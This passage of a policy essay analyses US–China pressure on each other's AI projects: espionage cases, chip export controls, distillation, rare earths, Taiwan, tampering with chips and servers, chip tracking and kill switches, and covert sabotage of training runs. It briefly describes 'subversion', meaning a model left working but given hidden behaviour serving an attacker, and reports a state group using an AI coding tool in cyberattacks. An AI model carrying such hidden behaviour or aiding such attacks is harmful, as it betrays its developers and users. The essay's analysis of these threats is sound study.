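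In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The judge wrote that the evidence showed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing.

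In October the American government also sanctioned Ding's company and four entities connected with a Chinese investment firm. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets.

In a second case, which is still an accusation, the FBI announced in October 2026 the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive conference room. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) describes the device as a $14 circuit board wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Nobody has publicly proved that a government was behind it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that former employees were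 not surprised, because staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

Other accusations involve AI models but no break-in at their developer. Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organizations, some of them successfully. American agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American ones, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

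None of these cases shows a government stealing the weights of a leading model. That is only weak evidence that no government has done so, since successful spies leave little to report and companies have reasons to keep quiet. For example, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023, but the public learned of it only the following year, from press reports summarized in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

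### Whether the tolerance would last

History gives some reason to think governments would tolerate spying even on a project they believed would decide their survival. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union for stealing the design of its atomic bomb. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. American leaders had planned to destroy the launch site if this happened, but President Kennedy held back.

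The atomic precedent is weaker than it looks because Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb, when a response could no longer prevent the loss. A government that discovered the theft of an AI model could still try to limit the damage by attacking the data centers where the thief was running it. It could also use cyberattacks, which are less drastic than anything that could have stopped the Soviet bomb in 1950. Sabotage is therefore a more likely response to stolen weights than war.

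Mild countermeasures could also cause trouble. If a laboratory removes every foreign spy, the rival government loses its best evidence that the project is harmless and may assume it is dangerous. Delaney gives this need for visibility as a second reason for supporters of MAIM to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security also helps thieves, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. A company might partly reconcile these aims by guarding its weights much more closely than its office messages.

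A government that catches a foreign spy can now treat the discovery as routine, but a published ladder might weaken that custom. If a rival has announced that covert sabotage comes after espionage, catching its spy looks like discovering the start of an attack. Inspections would reduce this danger by giving rivals an authorized view of a project. They would also make a network intrusion easier to interpret, because a government that could already inspect a data center would have fewer innocent reasons to hack it.

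## Open pressure short of sabotage

A government can put pressure on a rival's AI project without spying on it or damaging it, for instance by publicly accusing its owners or refusing to sell them chips. Hendrycks and colleagues leave such measures off their escalation ladder. They do recommend export controls, but mainly to keep AI chips away from terrorists and small rogue states. Yet the United States and China use open pressure more visibly than any other measure against each other's AI industries. Open pressure is also hard to place on a ladder that ranks secret measures below open ones, because a public ban on chip sales is milder than secretly ruining a training run.

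### Denial and coercion

Denial slows or weakens a project whatever its owner decides, while coercion gets the owner to choose to stop. A ban on chip sales is denial if it is meant only to leave the rival with fewer chips. It becomes coercion if the government offers to lift the ban once the rival does something specific, such as admitting inspectors to its largest data centers.

Coercion is harder. Schelling, who called it "compellence", argued that the target must know what to do and believe that doing it will end the pressure. If sanctions will continue either way, the target gains nothing by giving in.

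The United States restricted sales to two Chinese telecommunications companies but offered only one of them terms for relief. In April 2018, it barred American firms from selling parts to ZTE, which had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within a month. It then agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, replace its leadership and accept American monitors, and the United States lifted the ban in July. Huawei came under similar restrictions in 2019 but had no such terms to accept. It worked with Chinese suppliers to replace what it had lost, and by 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

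States have also given up strategic projects under pressure. In the 1970s, the United States privately threatened to withhold nuclear exports and loans from South Korea, which then canceled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that such threats work mainly on states that depend on the United States, and that these states usually give way before any sanctions begin. The states that do face sanctions are mostly those that have already decided they can bear them.

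China is much less dependent on the United States than South Korea was, and the demand would come from a competitor. Stopping would be dangerous for China if American companies carried on. Delaney thinks China would probably limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, but doubts that the United States could bind itself in advance not to abuse a decisive lead, since ordinary international pressure would no longer restrain it once it had one. China would therefore need some assurance about what American laboratories were doing, as well as a promise to lift sanctions.

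### What each measure does to a project

The table gives rough estimates for a large AI project in a country with its own technology industry.

| Measure | Effect on the project | Speed | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | None unless the owner changes course | Days | Easy, since few people know of it |
| Public accusation | Alerts companies that may stop dealing with the project | Days to months | Governments rarely retract one |
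| Indictment | Removes a few people or limits their travel | Months to years | Prosecutors can drop charges |
| Sanctions on a company | Cut it off from banks and suppliers | Weeks if it relies on foreign parts | Quick, if the executive has the authority |
| Chip export controls | Limit growth and repairs, while installed chips keep running | Months to years | Quick in law, but the buyer may have switched suppliers |
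| Investment limits | Reduce funding and foreign partnerships | Years | Easy in law, but lost deals may not return |
| Visa and travel limits | Reduce the supply of researchers | Years | Partial, since people settle elsewhere |
| Cutting off cloud access | Stops work on rented chips | Hours | Hours to days |
| Withholding other goods | Usually indirect, through suppliers | Months, once stocks run out | Quick, but buyers look for alternatives |

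A private warning lets a leader back down without humiliation, but the leader may think it is a bluff because the sender risks so little by giving it. The United States and China now have a forum for such warnings. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

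Measures against individuals can backfire. The United States held the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen under partial house arrest for five years on suspicion of communism. It let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead the Chinese missile program. American AI laboratories employ many Chinese researchers, so strict visa rules could send a rival the people it needs. Indictments can also start disputes. After Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request in 2018, China detained two Canadians. All three went home in September 2021, when American prosecutors agreed to defer her prosecution.

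Cutting off cloud access is the only measure in the table that could stop a training run the same day. It works only on rented computing, and using it even once gives every foreign customer a reason not to depend on the provider.

### American chip controls as a test

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such rentals. The rule requires a license for advanced chips for data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned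 buyers.

The controls work slowly partly because enforcement is slow. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) recounts the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia put it on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the rule on renting came 17 months later.

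The controls seem to have had some success as denial. Reuters, in the report carried by AsiaOne, credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese rivals are finding ways around them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes China's developers as facing a sudden squeeze from the new rule and from American companies guarding their models more closely. None of this measures how many months the controls have set China back. American companies also had a head start and more capital, and nobody can observe what China would have built with unlimited chips.

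The controls barely qualify as coercion. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced that the November rule was meant to prevent companies from evading existing restrictions, and it made no demands of Beijing in the announcement. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, an aim China cannot satisfy by changing its behavior.

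Washington has relaxed its chip controls in return for things other than restraint in AI. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. It reversed the decision that summer during trade talks, and Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. China could reasonably conclude that its access to chips depends on trade relations, and that restraint in AI would not improve that access. To use the controls coercively, Washington would offer specified chips in return for inspections and a halt to intelligence recursion. The offer would be risky because a state that broke the agreement would keep the chips.

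### The distillation advisory

Chinese developers can partly make up for their chip shortage through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes millions of requests to American models since late 2024, many of them through intermediaries that hid the customers' locations. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy and think that the Chinese government probably knew.

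At least one detail looks wrong. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The error does not undermine the general accusation, but a Chinese official could use it to dismiss the accusation.

The advisory is mostly meant to make distillation harder. It urges American AI companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A company can close an account at once, but the customer can open a new one. The accusation carried no ultimatum. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had not put the accused companies on its main export blacklist over distillation.

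Other measures followed quickly. In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and it separately imposed the sanctions connected with Linwei Ding's thefts from Google. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry called on Washington to revoke its restrictions and make good use of the new AI dialogue. The ministry also promised "all necessary measures" but did not specify any.

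### China's controls and its rare-earth leverage

On October 16, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, as part of a list of 40 that also covers biomedicine and solar power. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the restrictions would cover a model if its training took at least 10^26 calculations, it has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or it ranks among the world's ten best. Technology that is already public is exempt, as is ordinary use through apps and websites. Public comment closed on November 15, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules are issued.

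These controls would mainly keep Chinese technology and companies from leaving, and would do little to slow American laboratories, which are ahead. 荣 links the controls to Manus, a developer of AI agents that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. The draft contains no demands on Washington. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the draft as routine management not aimed at any particular country.

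China has much more leverage over materials. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and, in small amounts, in chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls, including case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. After President Trump met President Xi, China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries. This was much closer to coercion than the chip controls are, because each side knew what it had to give up and what it would get. But the bargain covered trade restrictions, and neither country agreed to slow its AI development.

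The suspension now runs only until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that earlier license requirements for seven rare earths remain in force. China has also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, but its ban on sales to the American military still stands, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

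The threat of losing Chinese rare earths may already be restraining Washington. Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. He did not mention rare earths, but they are among the most damaging exports China could withhold in such a dispute.

### The oil embargo of 1941

Economic pressure can make a conflict more likely if the target expects the pressure to get worse. Dale Copeland, a political scientist, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders give more weight to the trade they expect than to the trade they have now. A state that expects its supplies to run out may hurry to replace them, or fight while it still can.

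Japan in 1941 is the standard example. It bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and American officials then refused to release money for oil. The Japanese navy had fuel for about two years at most, so each month of waiting weakened it. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

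Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a total embargo. Jonathan Utley, in *Going to War with Japan* (1985), argues that he meant to let some oil through and that officials under Dean Acheson at the State Department turned the freeze into a complete cutoff. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), argues that the cutoff was deliberate policy, intended partly to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. If Utley is right, the way mid-level officials handled license applications helped bring on a war. Chip controls also work through licenses and leave officials similar discretion.

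The outcome also depended on what the United States demanded. Paul Schroeder argued in 1958 that it had first wanted Japan to stop expanding and loosen its ties with Germany, and might have achieved both. By November 1941 it was also insisting that Japan leave China, which Japanese leaders would not accept. On this account, the pressure was strong enough to coerce Japan, but the United States demanded too much in return for easing it.

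Scholars draw different lessons for today. Jeffrey Record of the US Air War College, in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), warns that a country under economic sanctions can see them as an act of war. Copeland has applied his theory to modern China. Michael Barnhart's history of Japan's war planning gives the comparison less support, because it traces the army's drive for self-sufficiency to the First World War, long before the embargo.

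Chips also differ from oil in that installed chips keep working for years, while a navy burns its fuel. China also makes some of its own chips. A chip ban therefore sets no deadline for China to act. An intelligence recursion could create one, because the side with fewer chips would then fall further behind every week.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the hardest case because one company there, TSMC, makes most of the world's leading AI chips within easy reach of Chinese forces. China could threaten that supply without firing on a factory. For example, its coast guard could start inspecting ships bound for the island. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores only about two weeks' supply of natural gas. If inspections delayed fuel shipments, power shortages would slow or stop chip production. American AI projects would keep the chips they had but could not expand.

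China has less to gain from capturing TSMC's factories than Japan had from capturing oil fields. Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of equipment, software and materials. But a state that fears a rival's AI might settle for stopping production for everyone.

American export controls reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's chip production stopped, because China can already buy fewer advanced chips from the island. It would still lose the ordinary Taiwanese chips that its electronics industry uses, and much of its foreign trade. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more AI chips at home, which would eventually make it less dependent on Taiwan. But that would give China a reason to act against Taiwan before the new factories can replace the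 island's and its leverage disappears. A crisis over Taiwan could also make higher rungs of the ladder more likely. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if the country were already fighting China over the island.

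## Intercepting and tampering with chips and equipment

A state that cannot cut off a rival's entire chip supply can still interfere with specific machines the rival has ordered. An AI cluster is a large group of chips wired together to work as one computer. Its parts pass through factories, ports and warehouses in many countries, and whoever controls one of those places can hold back a shipment, track it or alter its contents.

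### Four acts that people confuse

Blocking a shipment keeps the goods from arriving, while tracking it only shows where they go. A supplier can also openly add a feature, such as software that reports a chip's location or prevents the chip from running without a valid license. A hidden fault is a change the buyer doesn't know about, and it might break the machine or give an outsider access to it.

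| Act | Reversibility | Detectability | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a shipment | Goods can be released, but the lost months are gone | Obvious to the buyer | The buyer doubts that future orders will arrive |
| Tracking a shipment | Easy to stop | Known if the contract requires it; a hidden tracker may turn up on unpacking | Small if disclosed, larger if hidden |
| Open location or disabling feature | A disabled chip can be switched back on | Known before purchase | The buyer depends on whoever controls the switch |
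| Hidden fault | Poor, since the owner must find and replace every affected part | Difficult, especially inside a chip | Severe, since everything from the supplier becomes suspect |

Two of these acts can have the same physical effect but belong on different rungs. Suppose China bought chips under a published license that required monthly renewal. If Washington declined to renew it, the chips would stop working, and Beijing would probably treat this like a harsh sanction. If Washington instead disabled the same chips through an undisclosed switch, that would be covert sabotage, the second rung of Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder.

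### From chip design to cooling

Nvidia, AMD and Google design many of the leading AI chips, mostly with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A government can cut off this software, though there is nothing to seize at the design stage. The United States cut off Chinese chip designers in May 2025 and lifted the restrictions in early July. Someone inside a design company could also alter a design, but the change would appear in every chip made from it, including those bought by the attacker's own companies and armed forces.

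TSMC fabricates most of these chips with machines from a few suppliers, including ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The machines need regular servicing, so a supplier can hinder a factory long after the sale by refusing service. A bill now before Congress would require ASML and others to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Tampering with chips during fabrication would almost certainly require an insider, and the buyer would struggle to find a small change among billions of transistors.

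AI chips also need fast memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC does much of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. The governments of South Korea, Taiwan and the United States could therefore delay a project at this stage, but outsiders would again struggle to tamper with the hardware.

Servers are much more exposed. Companies such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro assemble the chips into finished machines and send them to a named customer. A customs officer can seize a server, and a freight company or reseller might be able to open it. Chips smuggled into China are especially exposed, because they pass through several resellers and the final buyer cannot easily complain to the manufacturer.

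Networking equipment offers similar opportunities. China has some leverage of its own here, because Chinese companies make many of the optical modules that carry data between servers in American clusters. They also make circuit boards, batteries and electrical equipment.

Large transformers can weigh more than 100 tons, are easy to track, and are slow to replace. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2019 federal officials took a Chinese-made transformer that had arrived in Houston for a Colorado substation and sent it to Sandia National Laboratories. The government has not published what Sandia found. Cooling equipment comes from many more suppliers, so blocking one shipment would cause a shorter delay. Its electronic controls, like a transformer's, could be altered before delivery.

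### Blocking and following shipments

The best-known success in blocking strategic goods involved Libya's nuclear program. In October 2003, American and British intelligence learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Its owner agreed to divert it to Italy, where officials removed the parts. Libya renounced the program two months later, but it had been negotiating with the United States and Britain since March, so the seizure may have hastened a decision it was already close to making.

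AI chips are harder to intercept because they are small enough to travel by air and smugglers can split an order among many front companies. In December 2025, American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). A Republican senator is demanding letters that would show what the Commerce Department had told Nvidia.

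In August 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, that American authorities had secretly put trackers in shipments of AI chips that they thought likely to be diverted to China. The practice appears to have been limited to shipments under investigation. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers, including machines from Dell and Supermicro. People involved in reselling such servers in China said they routinely checked for trackers. A tracker does nothing to the chips, but a buyer who finds a strange device in a server cannot be sure that the chips are unaffected.

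### Making chips report their location

A trusted server at a known location can also help verify where a chip is by timing the chip's reply to a message. Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, and a smuggler could only lengthen that time.

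Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighboring data centers it is in. The method also does not identify who is renting the chip. A chip kept offline sends no response, though the missing response may prompt an inspection.

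Some companies already use such methods. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centers to guard against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It has not said when the requirement will begin. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software combines data from servers with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips. By comparison, Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year.

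Congress may soon require something similar. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal notes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The Chip Security Act is therefore likely to become law, but it had not as of December 4.

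The act might change less than its supporters hope. It would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of checking whether exported chips had been diverted, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that company attestations or inspections could serve instead of signals from the chips. Laiba Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to act and calls for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move smuggled chips into or out of the building before they arrive.

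The industry disputes whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips, though these don't show how well the method resists a determined smuggler.

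### Licenses that can switch chips off

Tracking becomes a tool of coercion if the chips stop working when their license lapses. In 2025, Foster told Reuters that he wanted to keep improperly licensed chips from starting up. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring a license to operate advanced AI chips. The Chip Security Act does not go so far. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and put off more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until officials had studied them.

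A license to operate would make it less risky to offer China chips in return for restraint. If China broke the agreement, Washington could stop the cluster and restart it once inspectors were satisfied. Hendrycks and colleagues want chip firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, to include location features that would help stop smuggling. The same features could support bargaining between great powers.

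China would have little reason to run an important project on chips its rival could switch off. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that kill switches would also help hackers, who might find a way to use them. Nvidia had a commercial reason to oppose the switches, but the concern is sound, because anyone who stole the means of controlling them could stop as many chips as Washington could.

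Nvidia can already exert some of this pressure by deciding who gets chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company now requires neoclouds to provide customer lists before it allocates chips to them, and that it can take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule.

### What is known about hidden tampering

The best-documented case involves espionage. In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 National Security Agency document that Edward Snowden had leaked. It described how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign customers, took them to a secret location, installed surveillance devices, and sent them on in their original packaging. A photograph showed staff opening a box marked Cisco. Cisco said it had not cooperated, and its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote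 to President Obama asking for limits on such operations. The document shows that the method worked on ordinary commercial equipment, but the number of machines involved is not public.

In September 2024, Israel killed at least 37 people, including two children, and wounded about 3,000 by sabotaging pagers and walkie-talkies used by Hezbollah. Hezbollah had bought thousands of the pagers because it feared that Israel could track its members' phones. Israeli intelligence had arranged for the pagers to contain explosives and supplied them through front companies. The pagers exploded on September 17, and the walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged in November that he had approved the operation.

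A hidden fault also gives its owner a reason to act early in a crisis, before the other side can find it. American officials told Axios that Israel set off the pagers when it did because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover the tampering. One described the choice as "use it or lose it". Ten days after the explosions, Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and on October 1 it began a ground invasion. A state that had secretly altered a rival's servers might face the same pressure if the rival started inspecting them.

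The third case may never have happened. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek, citing 17 unnamed sources, reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny spy chips to Supermicro circuit boards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied the report in detail, and the American and British governments' cybersecurity agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published another article in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, but Supermicro's shares lost about 40% of their value on the day of the first report.

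### The dispute over the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weakened chip that the US government had just allowed Nvidia to sell again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. China has published no evidence of a backdoor.

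Beijing had other reasons to object, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and was bargaining with Washington over trade. The summons may therefore be weak evidence of what Chinese engineers believed. But the open debate in the United States over proposals in Congress to add location features to future chips made it easier to believe the accusation that existing chips already had hidden ones.

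### Why tampering is hard to use well

A hidden fault takes a long time to deliver because a chip spends months in production and must then be shipped to a data center, installed and tested. If intelligence recursion takes six months, as in the earlier example, a fault planted after it starts might reach few of the machines that matter. An attacker who wants a fault ready for use must therefore plant it while the rival's project still looks harmless, on much weaker evidence than the attacker would want before attacking.

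The attacker also has limited control over who is harmed. Servers change hands, and companies rent the same machines to hospitals, banks and universities. In Lebanon, some pagers exploded in shops and homes. An altered AI server would be much less likely to kill anyone, but it could damage the work of customers unconnected to the project. A fault in a widely sold chip could also affect the attacker's allies.

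Discovery also hurts innocent suppliers. Reuters found in 2015 that a major Chinese government purchasing list had included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. China had long wanted to favor its own suppliers, so Snowden's disclosures may have sped up a change that was already coming. Similarly, Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told new data centers receiving state money to use only Chinese AI chips, and had ordered some unfinished ones to remove foreign chips. Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. American sales restrictions also account for much of that loss.

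Tampering that becomes public can lead a rival to switch to its own suppliers. The rival may be slower for some years if their chips are worse. But once it has switched, the attacker can no longer block, track or alter those chips through its own companies, and so can lose much of the leverage that made the tampering possible.

### Whether suspicion alone slows a rival

An attacker might gain time without altering any machine if fear of tampering makes a rival inspect everything it buys. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more broadly that the threat of sabotage would divert a determined rival's money from research.

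Inspections would probably cause only a modest delay. A cluster of 100,000 chips might consist of 12,500 servers with eight chips each. If someone had altered 1% of the servers, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered server. At four hours per server, ten technicians could finish in 15 working days, and they could work while other servers were being installed. Checking every server would take the same team 625 working days, but a well-funded project could hire more people.

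If only five of the 12,500 servers had been altered, the same check would have about an 11% chance of finding one. Sampling also works only if the technicians recognize the change. If the fault were part of the chip's design, every chip would have it, and there might be no clean one to compare them with. A worried buyer would then have to trust the supplier or find another.

Iran's experience fits the more modest estimate. In January 2007, the head of its nuclear agency, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, said that about 50 centrifuges had exploded because someone had tampered with imported power supplies. He added that Iran now checked all imported instruments before using them. The checks may have slowed the work, but by November Iran had still installed nearly 3,000 centrifuges at the same site.

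People often cite a Cold War case as evidence of a stronger effect. In the early 1980s, the CIA fed flawed technology to Soviet agents who were stealing Western technology. Thomas Reed, who served on the National Security Council staff, wrote in *At the Abyss* (2004) that the Soviets eventually discovered this and could no longer tell which stolen equipment was sound. Reed did not say how long the delay was. His more famous claim, that the operation blew up a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, remains unconfirmed, and a former KGB official denied it.

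The H20 is the closest AI example. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying a useful chip after an unproven accusation. If real fear drove that decision, China lost far more computing power by avoiding the chips than it would have by inspecting them. But Beijing may have mainly wanted to help its own chipmakers and used the suspicion as a pretext.

Suspicion is also a poor tool for coercion because the attacker cannot easily withdraw it. A government can release a shipment or renew a license when its rival concedes, but it would struggle to prove that it had never tampered with the chips.

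## Covert damage to training runs and model weights

A state that did not alter a rival's machines before delivery can still try to covertly sabotage the work done on them, which is the second rung of Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder. Training runs fail so often on their own that the victim may not suspect sabotage. But because failures are frequent, developers have learned to recover quickly, which limits the damage an attacker can do while staying hidden.

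### What an attacker could damage

Hendrycks and colleagues name several targets, including the data a model learns from, its weights, the chips, and the software that keeps a run going when chips fail. The harm to the project depends on which target is attacked.

| Target | Main cost to the project | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Quality, and confidence if nobody knows which data are sound | Filters remove some bad data, and tests can expose a weak model |
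| Weights | Time, because the project returns to an earlier checkpoint | Developers keep many copies and record how well each one performs |
| Chips, by making them fail more often | Time | Automatic restarts and spare machines |
| Training software | Time, and quality if calculations go wrong | Engineers can repeat a calculation on other machines and compare |

Insiders can reach all of these targets, and they know what the company's monitoring misses. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern for allegedly interfering with the training of its AI models (Fortune, 2024). The company then sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), it accuses the intern of tampering with a research project in June and July because of a grievance over resources. ByteDance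 says its official projects were unaffected. If the accusation is true, an intern interfered with a major company's AI training without any government's help.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish between sabotage, which makes a model weaker, and subversion, which leaves the model working but gives it hidden behavior that serves the attacker. They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect, because developers regularly test what their models can do. Direct tampering with weights also tends to cause a sudden drop in performance that stands out against the records kept with each checkpoint. This is a problem for MAIM because it relies on sabotaging a rival's model, and developers are better at catching sabotage than subversion.

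### Why training offers cover

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

Individual machines have since become more reliable, but clusters have grown. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a later Meta training job on about 32,000 chips. The equivalent figure for Llama 3 is about 3.8, assuming eight chips per server. With 100,000 chips, however, the paper estimates a failure every 18 minutes.

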